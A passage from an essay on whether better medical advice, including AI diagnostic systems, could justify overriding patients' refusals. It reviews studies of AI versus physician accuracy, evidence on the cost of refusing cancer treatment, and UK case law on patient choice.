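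This limits the accuracy of any adviser who always recommends the treatment that gives the longest life. If the volunteers' answers reflected what would be best for them, he would be wrong about a fifth of them even if his survival forecasts were perfect, so his accuracy in the calculation of what is lost by deferring could not exceed 0.8. A patient who believed his forecasts and knew her own priorities could choose better than he did. A better treatment would improve his accuracy more than better forecasts would. If 90 per cent of patients survived after surgery, surgery would be the wrong choice only for people whose *v* was below 0.39.

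The volunteers' answers may not be a good guide to what patients want. None of the volunteers had cancer, as Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in the letter *Speech and Survival* (1982), and a real patient's anxiety or depression would affect her decision. But *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997) reports a similar figure for 46 laryngectomy patients, 20 per cent of whom would have accepted a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. Of 13 health care providers, 46 per cent thought that their patients would accept such a trade. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the providers weren't estimating how many patients would accept it. Still, the answers give little reason to think that providers know their patients' priorities, and these providers may have underestimated how much patients cared about survival.

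Treatment has changed since 1981. Many patients now have chemotherapy with radiation instead of surgery, and for T3 tumours the two approaches may control the cancer equally well. But a larynx that survives treatment often works badly, so patients still have to decide which losses they can live with. Upton, Sridhar and colleagues surveyed 151 people treated for laryngeal cancer at three American centres (*Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, 2026). Each person made 15 choices between imaginary treatments with different results, and the researchers calculated how much each result influenced the choices. On average, swallowing accounted for 25.7 per cent of that influence, lifespan for 21.5 per cent, the chance of a cure for 14 per cent and voice for only 9.2 per cent.

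These percentages depend partly on the options in the survey. The worst result for swallowing was never being able to swallow anything again, and swallowing would probably have mattered less if the researchers had offered only milder problems. The patients also differed widely. The standard deviation for lifespan was 9.3 percentage points, so some patients gave it perhaps twice as much weight as others. An adviser who knew only the diagnosis couldn't tell how much weight a particular patient gave to lifespan.

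### Disputes that better medicine can settle

Many patients who refuse treatment want the same thing as their doctors but are wrong about how to get it. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, distinguishes these patients from those who want something else. He describes Horace Johnson, a 40-year-old man with diabetes and gangrene in his little toe. His doctor, Dr Garcia, thinks he could die unless a surgeon removes the toe. Johnson refuses the operation, and a psychiatrist finds him eccentric but competent. Groll imagines several possible reasons for his refusal.

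| Mr Johnson's reason for refusing | What he and Dr Garcia disagree about | Can better medical knowledge settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operation won't work, and he will recover without it | The means to a shared end | Yes, from studies of the operation and an understanding of gangrene |
| God generally cures people with this kind of gangrene | The means to a shared end | Yes, by checking how often such people recover without surgery |
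| God will cure him in particular | The means to a shared end | No, or at least not until he recovers or dies |
| He would rather die with ten toes than live with nine | The end itself | No, because no study could show how much a toe should matter to him |

A wide expertise gap clearly matters when Mr Johnson thinks the operation won't work. It may matter more as medicine improves, because Groll counts a dispute as medically assessable if medicine could settle it in principle. Doctors know enough about vegetables and the human body to say that a diet of raw vegetables would fail as a treatment for gangrene, even if nobody has ever tested it. An adviser who understood the body far better could answer many questions that doctors now can't.

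It isn't always obvious whether a doctor and patient disagree about means or ends. Groll describes a woman who wants a surgeon to remove her healthy leg because she feels she is a legless person in the wrong body. She and her doctor both say they want her to be as healthy as possible, so they seem to disagree only about the means. But they have different ideas of what health is, and more facts about amputation wouldn't resolve that. An adviser who treated every refusal as a medical mistake would often misunderstand why the patient disagreed.

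The bioethicist Robert Veatch concluded that doctors seldom know what is best for their patients. Medical well-being is only one part of a good life, and medical aims can conflict with each other, as when a drug that relieves pain shortens life. Groll thinks Veatch goes too far, because a doctor can know something without knowing it as a doctor. Dr Garcia can be confident that losing a toe is better than dying. She knows this as most sensible people do, so she may say it to Mr Johnson, but she shouldn't present it as a medical finding.

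Groll's reply to Veatch also weakens a common defence of the veto, that nobody else can ever know what a patient should want. Dr Garcia seems to know, so an unusually wise adviser might know more than many of his patients about what is worth wanting.

But he couldn't prove it the way he could prove his medical skill. Anyone can compare a surgeon's forecasts with the number of patients alive three years later, but no such test shows whether a patient ought to prefer six years with a voice to ten without one. An adviser might have an almost perfect record of predicting survival but no record of judging what survival is worth, so people with good reason to trust his forecasts would still have to take his judgement about their priorities on faith. Common sense may be enough to decide about Mr Johnson's toe, but it isn't enough to work out how many years of life a singer's voice is worth to her.

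### Values inside a ranking

Software can answer such questions without anyone noticing. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It drew on a patient's medical record, published research and training by oncologists at a New York hospital. It listed treatments in green if it recommended them, amber if they were worth considering and red if it advised against them. The ranking was meant to prolong life, whether or not the patient wanted that most. For the singer with a T3 tumour in 1981, such a ranking would have put surgery first.

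McDougall argues that if a system that ranks treatments relies on fixed and hidden values, medicine may drift back towards paternalism. Doctor and patient can still discuss the ranking and choose a lower option, but McDougall thinks this brings in the patient's values too late, because they should determine the ranking itself. She recommends "value-flexible" systems, which would ask what a patient wants from treatment and rank the options accordingly.

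The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that machine learning could use data from very many patients to make medicine more personal. He also accused McDougall of confusing advice with decision-making, since a system that recommends surgery doesn't decide whether the patient has it. McDougall answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

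Di Nucci is right that advice leaves the patient free to refuse, but "personal" can refer to her prognosis or to her values. With enough data, a system might predict how a particular tumour will respond to radiation, which would make the forecast more personal but wouldn't show how much the patient minds losing her voice. Such a system could improve on Watson in every medical respect and still rank treatments by a value she doesn't share.

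*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) calls this danger "machine paternalism" but proposes a milder remedy than McDougall's. Doctors would learn what a system is designed to achieve, explain this to patients and ask what matters to them. That should work well when there are two treatments and one obvious trade-off. It would be harder if a system ranked a dozen treatments by survival and each also affected pain, fertility and energy. A doctor who knew only that the ranking was by survival couldn't easily work out the right order for a patient who cared more about the other effects. Re-ranking the treatments based on her answers would help her much more than a warning about the original ranking.

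All of these proposals depend on asking the patient. A value-flexible system can be extremely good at finding the treatment that best fits her answers, but she still has to give them.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

The veto is harder to defend if an adviser can also predict what a patient values. A human doctor usually knows too little about the patient to do this. As Groll points out in *Medicine and Well-Being*, the doctor may have only a few minutes with a patient he first heard of when he picked up her chart. A machine with access to thirty years of her messages and medical records might predict her values better than her friends could.

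Researchers have proposed tools of this kind for patients who can't decide for themselves. When such a patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative or friend what she would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies, most of them using imaginary situations, and found that these surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68 per cent of the time. In 2010 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version that would use a large language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing.

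A single figure for accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients with cancer of the larynx want surgery and 20 want radiotherapy. A program that predicts surgery for everybody is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with the surrogates' 68 per cent, but it is wrong about all 20 who would give up years of life to keep their voices. A program with 95 per cent accuracy could still be wrong about a quarter of those 20. People with unusual values have the most to fear from being treated like everyone else, and a statistical model is most likely to get them wrong. Training a model on the patient's own words should help, but only if she has written something relevant, and few people have ever discussed what they would give up to go on speaking.

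Sharadin (2019) raises other problems using the case of Mr T, an incapacitated 88-year-old who has nobody to speak for him. Someone has to decide which facts about Mr T a predictor may use and how much weight each should carry, and there may be several reasonable ways to do both. His age and illness seem acceptable, but it is less clear whether his income or religion should count. If two reasonable models give different predictions about whether he would want a ventilator, a doctor can't choose the more accurate one, because nobody will ever find out what Mr T would have said.

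A patient who can speak doesn't present that difficulty, which makes it tempting to use predictors more widely. One argument for them is that relatives' biases distort their view of what a patient wants. Patients have biases too, as Conly and many psychologists have emphasised. At least one bioethicist has therefore asked whether accepting predictors for incapacitated patients reopens the question of overruling competent ones, but has not recommended that doctors do so.

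We have good reason to treat the two cases differently. A daughter's opinion matters mainly as evidence of what her unconscious father would want, so better evidence can replace it. Groll calls a competent patient's refusal "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the matter rather than serving as evidence for someone else to weigh.

Using a predictor to overrule a competent patient is also odd, apart from any question of rights. If it is supposed to predict what she will choose, and she chooses something else, then its prediction was wrong, and the mismatch is no reason to overrule her.

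Someone who wanted to overrule her would therefore have to predict something other than her choice, such as what she would choose if she were calm and well informed. Such a prediction could be useful. Suppose a woman has told her family for years that she would accept dialysis, but refuses it at three in the morning after a frightening conversation. A predictor might flag the refusal as out of character, which would be a strong reason to explain the treatment again and ask her later that morning. If she still refused, her doctor would have to choose between following her informed decision and following a forecast of it.

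Even a perfect forecast of someone's choice doesn't replace her consent. A bank that knew for certain a customer would apply for a loan on Friday still couldn't open one in her name on Thursday. Doctors sometimes have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but they can ask her when she is awake.

### "You'll thank me later"

The most persuasive argument for overriding a patient's refusal is that the patient would later approve. Suppose a doctor is 99 per cent sure that a woman who refuses a laryngectomy today would, in five years, be glad to have had it anyway. The doctor wouldn't be imposing his values on her, since she would come to agree with him. Parents reason this way when they make a child practise the piano or have a painful filling. If she is nearly certain to be grateful later, it can seem perverse to let her present fear prevent the operation.

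A patient's later gladness about a treatment is strong evidence that the treatment is good for him when it fits what he already wants. A man who longs to walk again but refuses a hip replacement out of panic will probably be grateful if he has the operation. But the operation is good for him because he already wants to walk, and predicting his gratitude adds only some confidence that the operation will succeed.

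The argument that doctors may treat a patient if she would later approve is supposed to work even when treatment conflicts with her present aims, but it has trouble with fatal refusals. If doctors treat her against her will and she lives, she may be glad or sorry. If they respect her refusal and she dies, she can't be glad that they did. Most survivors of most illnesses are happy to be alive, so the argument would justify almost any life-saving treatment, including a blood transfusion for many Jehovah's Witnesses. Later approval can never support respecting a fatal refusal, so it isn't a fair test of whether to respect one.

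When a patient would survive either treatment, she may later be glad of whichever one she had, because people tend to make the best of their situation. A woman who loses her voice to surgery may learn to speak with a valve, make friends at a support group and feel that the operation was worth it. If she had chosen radiotherapy, keeping her voice but accepting a higher risk of the cancer returning, she might have been just as grateful for the evenings she spent singing. Suppose the adviser predicts a 95 per cent chance that she will be glad after surgery and the same chance after radiotherapy. These predictions don't help him choose between the treatments, because they reflect how cheerful she is likely to be after either one.

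The surveys of priorities in laryngeal cancer fit this worry, although they don't prove it. In an earlier survey by some of the researchers behind the 2026 one, healthy people gave most weight to lifespan, then to voice and then to swallowing. Upton and colleagues found that people who had been through treatment put swallowing first and gave voice less than half as much weight as lifespan. The two surveys questioned different people and didn't describe the possible results in exactly the same way, so they can't show that anyone changed her mind. But if illness and treatment do change what people value, a former patient's contentment may reflect values the treatment gave her, and it would be partly circular to count that contentment in favour of forcing the treatment on someone else. If later contentment were enough to justify forcing a treatment on people, it would justify forcing them to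 take a drug that made everyone who took it delighted to have taken it.

A defender of the argument could reply that adaptation often teaches people something. Before the operation, a patient may expect life without a natural voice to be unbearable, then discover afterwards that it isn't. Her later judgement rests on better information, so it deserves more trust than her earlier one. This is a fair point, and doctors should tell frightened patients how others have coped. But in this case the dispute is about means, because she wants a bearable life and is wrong about whether surgery would give her one. The adviser can tell her about people who felt as she does now and were content a year later, and introduce her to some of them so she can hear how they speak. If she believes all of it and still refuses because singing is what she lives for, she isn't making a forecasting error. She might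 care less about singing in five years, but that wouldn't show that she was wrong to care about it now.

A person can also be glad of a result and still object to how it came about. If the police wrongly arrest a man on his way to the airport and the plane he would have caught crashes, he will be very glad he missed it, but they still had no right to arrest him. Dax Cowart suffered terrible burns in a gas explosion in Texas in 1973 and repeatedly asked his doctors to stop treating him, but they continued for months. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he still maintained that his doctors should have respected his refusal. Even if an adviser had correctly predicted his happiness in 1973, that prediction would not have given the adviser permission to override his refusal.

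Cowart could also have been mistaken in thinking that his doctors acted wrongly, but his view is still a serious problem for an argument whose whole appeal is that it defers to the patient's later judgement. To use that judgement consistently, the adviser would have to predict whether the patient would approve of having been forced, as well as whether she would enjoy the life that followed. Many patients might approve, but those who wouldn't are likely to include the ones who had thought hardest about refusing.

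Some patients also have no settled preference to predict. A singer with a new diagnosis may never have considered whether she would rather live ten years without her voice or six with it. Both are worth wanting, and her past might support either choice. Choosing the six years might commit her to music in a way she hadn't been before, and lead her to plan concerts and turn down other work. Another singer with the same history might choose the ten years, learn to speak with a valve and start teaching. Each could have chosen well, partly because of what she did afterwards.

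An adviser might still predict what each of them would choose. He could notice that the first singer always put music ahead of comfort, or find a pattern in her brain that nobody else could see. But if he arranged her treatment before she had thought about it, she would have six years with a voice without ever having decided that it was worth giving up the other four. She might become committed to that choice anyway, as people often grow into lives that others chose for them, but she could reasonably say that the commitment should have been hers to make.

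Most medical decisions aren't like the singer's. Choosing an antibiotic doesn't help a patient discover who she is, and if she has an infected finger, she would usually be happy to let a reliable adviser choose. Even for serious illnesses, one treatment is often so much better than the others that anyone who wants to live would take it. But the exceptions include many of the refusals that doctors find most painful, because the patient understands the forecast and wants something else.

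## How large is the gap in medicine now, and what does lay error cost?

Some medical questions, such as whether a headache comes from bleeding in the brain, have the same right answer regardless of the patient's values, so researchers can measure how often doctors, AI systems and laypeople answer them correctly. Recent measurements show a wide gap on some tasks and almost none on others.

### Diagnosis from written records

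*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), published in *Science* in April 2026, compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The study used several sets of written cases and the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. For each emergency patient, o1 and two senior physicians read what the record contained at three points and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists, and they usually couldn't tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

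| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was widest at triage, when staff know least about the patient. By admission it was less than three points ahead of the better physician. It also missed the diagnosis in about a third of cases at triage, so its advantage over these doctors didn't make it reliable.

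Some of the other tests produced much larger gaps. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview (an early version of o1) had a median score of 89 per cent, against 34 per cent for physicians with their usual reference tools, though five cases is a very small sample. On six older diagnostic puzzles, its lead over physicians was not statistically significant. It also did not do significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) titled an early version of the paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title in *Science* leaves out "superhuman".

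The emergency study tested whether o1 and the physicians could name a disease from text. Doctors on a ward can also see how a patient looks and hear how distressed she sounds. Emergency staff often have more urgent decisions to make than choosing the exact diagnosis, such as who needs treatment first and who can go home. The researchers didn't test whether any patient would have fared better with o1's advice, and they called for trials to find out.

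### Advice in working clinics

Google and a Boston hospital tried a chatbot called AMIE on 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), each patient answered AMIE's questions in a text chat up to five days before the visit. A physician watched each chat in case it became unsafe, but none had to be stopped. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses and found that AMIE had listed the right one in 90 per cent of cases. Graders who didn't know whether AMIE or a clinician had written what they were reading rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinicians' and its treatment plans about as safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

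The study doesn't show how AMIE would compare with clinicians working alone, because the clinicians received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. It also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems.

A much larger trial in Kenya tested whether AI advice makes patients better off. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model built into their record system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients where there are few doctors. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per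 cent lower with AI. But the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The officers with AI did keep better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* that many patients in general practice get better on their own or need little treatment, so it might take a trial of more than 100,000 people to detect a small improvement in their health. If he is right, a wide expertise gap may do little harm in everyday medicine, because the harm from deferring to a patient depends on how much a wrong choice would hurt her as well as on how often she makes one.

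### People with a good adviser still choose badly

These studies compare AI with clinicians, but doctors have a duty to defer to patients, so the gap between adviser and layperson matters more. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured that gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about an imaginary patient, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

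When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and picked the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

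The models were about 60 percentage points ahead of their users at naming a condition but only about 12 points ahead at deciding what to do. An adviser can understand an illness very well and still be fairly poor at judging whether someone needs an ambulance. The smaller gap is more relevant to the duty to defer, because a doctor who overrides a patient overrides the patient's decision, however little the patient knows about the disease.

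Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of the conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they had the full scenario. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the person never added any more symptoms. People also did hardly better than chance at choosing from the conditions the models suggested. About 34 per cent of the conditions that came up in conversation were correct, compared with about 39 per cent of the ones people wrote down at the end.

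The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Doctors also find it hard to use good advice. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the six diagnostic puzzles in the *Science* paper, but physicians who could consult it scored only 76 per cent, and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent.

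Explaining the advice doesn't seem to be enough, which could support letting advisers overrule patients, but that would fix only part of the problem. If a patient hasn't mentioned her stiff neck, an adviser who overrules her still doesn't know about it. About 26 of the 60 points were lost before a relevant condition came up at all, and giving the adviser more authority wouldn't recover those.

Newer systems may be better at getting that information. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 from participants who were pretending to be ill. AMIE, which keeps asking questions until it has more complete information, did much better with real patients, although the two studies scored diagnoses differently.

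### What refusing treatment costs

Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to refuse cancer treatment, so they have to compare people who refused it with people who didn't. Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018, Journal of the National Cancer Institute) did this for four common cancers that hadn't spread to distant parts of the body. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death*, they searched the records of 1.68 million American patients and found 281 who had chosen alternative medicine instead of any conventional treatment. They matched each one with two similar patients who had accepted conventional treatment.

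The overall hazard ratio in the abstract on theMednet is 2.50, so the patients who chose alternative medicine died at two and a half times the rate of the others. The ratio was 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for colorectal cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer. For prostate cancer, survival did not differ over about five years, probably because many men with early prostate cancer can live a long time under observation alone.

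The patients who chose alternative medicine tended to be younger, healthier and richer than other patients, which should have helped them live longer. If the matching missed some of those advantages, refusing conventional treatment was even more dangerous than the figures show. But patients who reject all conventional care may miss check-ups or delay treatment for other illnesses, which would make refusing the cancer treatment look more harmful than it was. The database recorded only the first treatment, so some of the 281 may have accepted surgery or chemotherapy later.

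Two studies from 2026 found a similar pattern.

| Study | Patients who declined treatment | Five-year survival: declined | Five-year survival: accepted | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson and colleagues | 281 with one of four cancers, who chose only alternative medicine | about 55% | 78% | 2.50 |
| Ayoade and colleagues | 273 with breast cancer, who chose only alternative medicine | 60.1% | 85.4% | 3.67 |
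| Andreasen and colleagues | 21 with colorectal cancer in the liver, who refused surgery | 19% | 36% | 1.87 |

Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer*, examined the records of 2.16 million American women. Those who had no treatment did about as badly as those who had only alternative medicine, with a hazard ratio of 3.53. But the untreated women hadn't necessarily refused treatment. They were older, and far more of them had cancer that had already spread. Patients can go without a treatment for different reasons. Among the older people with early cervical cancer in *Survival by Treatment Recommendation and Receipt Among Older Patients*, those with no record of receiving or refusing radiotherapy died at less than half the rate of those who refused it, perhaps because many in the first group didn't need it.

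The Danish study is closer to the case of a patient who refuses good advice. In *Understanding Surgery Refusal in Patients with Colorectal Liver Metastases*, Andreasen, Knøfler and colleagues (2026) identified 1,478 Copenhagen hospital patients with liver tumours that surgeons could remove. Only 21 refused surgery, and their median survival was 2.4 years, compared with 4.8 years for similar patients who had it. With so few refusals, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true hazard ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 3.43.

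Some of the 21 said they didn't feel fit enough for an operation. If they were right, they might have died early even with surgery, and the study's estimate of the harm from refusing would be too high. The researchers matched patients on a standard scale of how well they could cope with daily life, but a patient may notice weakness that the scale misses. Others didn't want another operation or preferred chemotherapy. A patient who knew the odds and didn't want more surgery may have got what she wanted.

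Skyler Johnson, who led the 2018 study, makes a similar point in an interview on Cancer Health. He was surprised that the difference in survival wasn't larger, and he said some people might accept lower survival to avoid the side effects of treatment. The harm from lay error therefore depends on how many of these patients would have chosen differently if they had understood what they were giving up, and the number of deaths alone doesn't measure that.

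These refusals greatly harmed the people who made them but added few deaths overall. Even if choosing alternative medicine caused the whole difference in survival in Johnson's study, it would account for about 65 extra deaths within five years among 1.68 million patients. The true number is probably higher, since patients often don't tell their doctors about alternative treatments, and Ayoade and colleagues suspect that many who used them are recorded as untreated. Still, most people with a curable cancer accept treatment voluntarily, so abolishing the veto would change the treatment of very few.

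### What would count as almost never wrong?

None of the systems in these studies is close to infallible, though newer ones will probably do better. A hospital that wanted to override patients would need to know how often its adviser was right about the patients who refused, which could differ from how often it was right about all patients. Suppose an adviser is wrong about 10 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 1,000 refuse its advice. If the mistakes are spread evenly, it is probably right about all 40. But people may be more likely to refuse advice that doesn't suit them. If all 10 mistakes concern patients who refuse, a hospital that overrode all 40 would harm 10 of them.

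The Kenyan trial provides some evidence on disputed cases, although the disputes were with clinical officers, not patients. The AI system raised a red alert when it classified something in an officer's notes as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed its advice in 1,000 of these cases and rated it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in only 195, and the experts thought their decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 284. So the AI's advice was usually reasonable, and the officers often ignored it without good cause. But the experts rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases, or about 4 per cent, which is too many to call the AI almost never wrong in disputes.

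It would take a lot of evidence to show that an adviser is almost never wrong. Even if o1 had diagnosed all 76 emergency patients correctly, its true error rate could still have been nearly 4 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,000 disputed cases without a single mistake to be 95 per cent confident that an adviser is wrong in fewer than one in a thousand. If 1.4 per cent of patients refused, as in Copenhagen, researchers would have to follow more than 200,000 patients to find 3,000 refusals.

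They would also need a reliable way to decide who was right. The two physicians who graded the emergency diagnoses gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time. Graders who disagree that often can't show that an adviser is right 99.9 per cent of the time, though they can show that it is better than another. Tracking patients' outcomes helps only partly, since no one can observe how a patient who refused surgery would have done with it.

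An adviser should also know when it is likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated adviser is right in 90 per cent of the cases where it claims to be 90 per cent sure. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an adviser that was right 70 per cent of the time would be well calibrated if it claimed to be 70 per cent sure of everything. But if an adviser could reliably pick out cases where it had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a hospital could consider overriding patients only in those cases.

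The *Science* researchers found that clinicians' probability estimates for five primary care cases varied much more than o1-preview's, so AI may have an advantage here. But according to NEJM Clinician, language models still confidently make things up when the right answer is "I don't know". Patients can easily mistake that confidence for knowledge. One participant in Bean's study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

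### When everyone has the same adviser

If a thousand doctors are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, many of their mistakes will differ, so a patient who gets bad advice from one may get good advice from another. If ten million people use one AI adviser that is wrong once in a thousand decisions, it makes 10,000 mistakes for every ten million decisions. Its average accuracy is 99.9 per cent whether those mistakes are scattered across unrelated cases or all come from one false belief about one drug. In the second case, everybody who ought to avoid the drug would get it, and anyone who asked the same adviser for a second opinion would get the same bad advice.

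The models Bean and colleagues tested were inconsistent enough that some mistakes affected only some of the people describing the same symptoms, as with the two who described a brain haemorrhage. The researchers reasonably want models to answer more consistently, but a perfectly consistent adviser that misjudged one set of symptoms would misjudge them for every patient who had them.

Patients' right to refuse treatment can limit the damage when an adviser makes the same mistake with many of them. Suppose the adviser recommends a harmful drug to 10,000 people, and 3 per cent refuse it, as they would refuse any drug. That spares 300 people, and doctors can compare their health with that of the people who took it. If the drug makes people dizzy, 30 per cent may stop taking it, which spares many more and gives doctors a reason to investigate. If the adviser could compel everyone to take the drug,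 doctors would lose both the warning and the comparison. The comparison wouldn't prove that the drug was harmful, because people who refuse treatment differ from people who accept it, as the cancer studies show, but it might justify a proper trial.

Laypeople can sometimes catch an adviser's mistakes without any medical training. Some of Bean's participants steered the conversation away from a model's error. One seems to have deliberately held back information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. A patient may also know that the scan on the screen isn't hers, or that she reacted badly to the prescribed drug ten years ago.

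The veto won't help if patients can't notice the mistake, as when a drug slowly damages the liver without causing symptoms. It won't help much if they trust the adviser completely, or if they check its advice by asking the same model at home. Patients can also share a mistake. If a million people refuse a vaccine because of the same false rumour, their agreement isn't evidence about the vaccine. And the veto only lets patients refuse treatment, so it doesn't help a patient whose adviser has missed her cancer and recommended none.

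A hospital worried about shared mistakes could instead get a second opinion from a system that another company built from different data. That might catch more errors than patients would, including a missed cancer, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's right to refuse. But neither system would feel the side effects of the drugs, and if both learned from the same published trials, they would share any mistakes in those trials.

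## How do guidelines and algorithms already limit patients' choices?

Doctors, hospitals and insurers limit patients' choices without forcing treatment on anyone. Suppose a woman with liver disease wants a transplant. Her doctor may think it wouldn't help and never offer it. The hospital may only put patients on its waiting list if their blood tests give a high enough score. Even if she is on the list, the next liver may go to someone else. Her insurer may refuse to pay, or the surgeons may set a condition, such as six months without alcohol.

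Limits like these could be early signs that the duty to defer is weakening as medical knowledge and software improve. They could also have little to do with the expertise gap, since hospitals were short of livers long before they had software to rank patients for transplants.

### A right to refuse, but not to demand

Oliver Burke, a 45-year-old Englishman with a degenerative brain condition, challenged guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. His condition would eventually stop him swallowing, but his mind would probably stay clear until he was close to death. He feared that doctors would one day decide his life wasn't worth living and stop feeding him through a tube. A High Court judge agreed with much of his case, reasoning that if a competent patient wants a treatment, it is in the patient's best interests. The judge declared parts of the guidance unlawful.

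In *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal set those declarations aside. The judges said that a patient has a "paramount right to refuse treatment" but can't insist on a particular treatment regardless of its nature. The doctor decides which options would benefit the patient overall and offers those, and the patient may choose one or refuse them all. If he asks for a different treatment that she thinks isn't clinically justified, she needn't provide it, but she should offer to arrange a second opinion.

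The Court of Appeal judges also thought Burke had nothing to fear. Once a hospital accepts a patient, its staff must take reasonable steps to keep him alive. According to the court, that duty comes from the hospital's responsibility for his care, and his wish to live only reinforces it. A doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by withdrawing tube feeding against his wishes would be guilty of murder. But in the last stage of dying, when tube feeding may no longer prolong life and may even shorten it, a doctor could refuse to continue it.

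This asymmetry between refusing and demanding doesn't depend on an expertise gap. A surgeon who falls ill can't order an equally good surgeon to operate on her, but she can stop him from operating. Her refusal only requires him to leave her alone, while her demand would require him to perform an operation he thinks is wrong.

The asymmetry gives much less protection to people who need help with everything. The Court of Appeal (2023) allowed clinicians to keep withholding boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps from JJ, a quadriplegic prisoner who wanted them. The clinicians had prescribed a soft diet because he might choke to death on other food, and they feared prosecution if he did. A prisoner with the same choking risk who could use his arms could have fed himself. JJ needed others to feed him, so his clinicians' freedom not to act gave them control over what he ate.

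Doctors can also misjudge which treatments are worth offering, for reasons that have little to do with medicine. The Disability Rights Commission told the judges in Burke's case about Jane Campbell, a severely disabled woman who caught pneumonia in 2003. Two consultants were inclined to think she wouldn't want a ventilator if she needed one to survive. They changed their minds after her husband showed them a photograph of her receiving her degree.

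### Who decides what counts as an option?

A patient can't choose a treatment she has never heard of. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby and told her doctor she was worried about a vaginal birth. Diabetic women had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The doctor didn't mention this because she thought Montgomery would then ask for a caesarean, and that caesareans weren't in women's interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

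In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court found a doctor negligent and held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Doctors cannot defend withholding this information by showing that other responsible doctors would have withheld it too. The judges thought the law should treat patients as adults who can accept risks and live with the consequences.

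Eight years later the court had to decide what made an alternative reasonable. Neil McCulloch went into a Scottish hospital twice with chest pains. A cardiologist didn't suggest anti-inflammatory drugs, because McCulloch wasn't in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drugs, which some other doctors would have prescribed.

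In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the patient's family. It held that doctors may use professional judgment to decide which treatments are reasonable alternatives, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports their decision. The court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If a doctor thinks only four are reasonable and has that support, she needn't mention the other six, even if other responsible doctors would offer them. She must still explain all four, including any she wouldn't choose herself.

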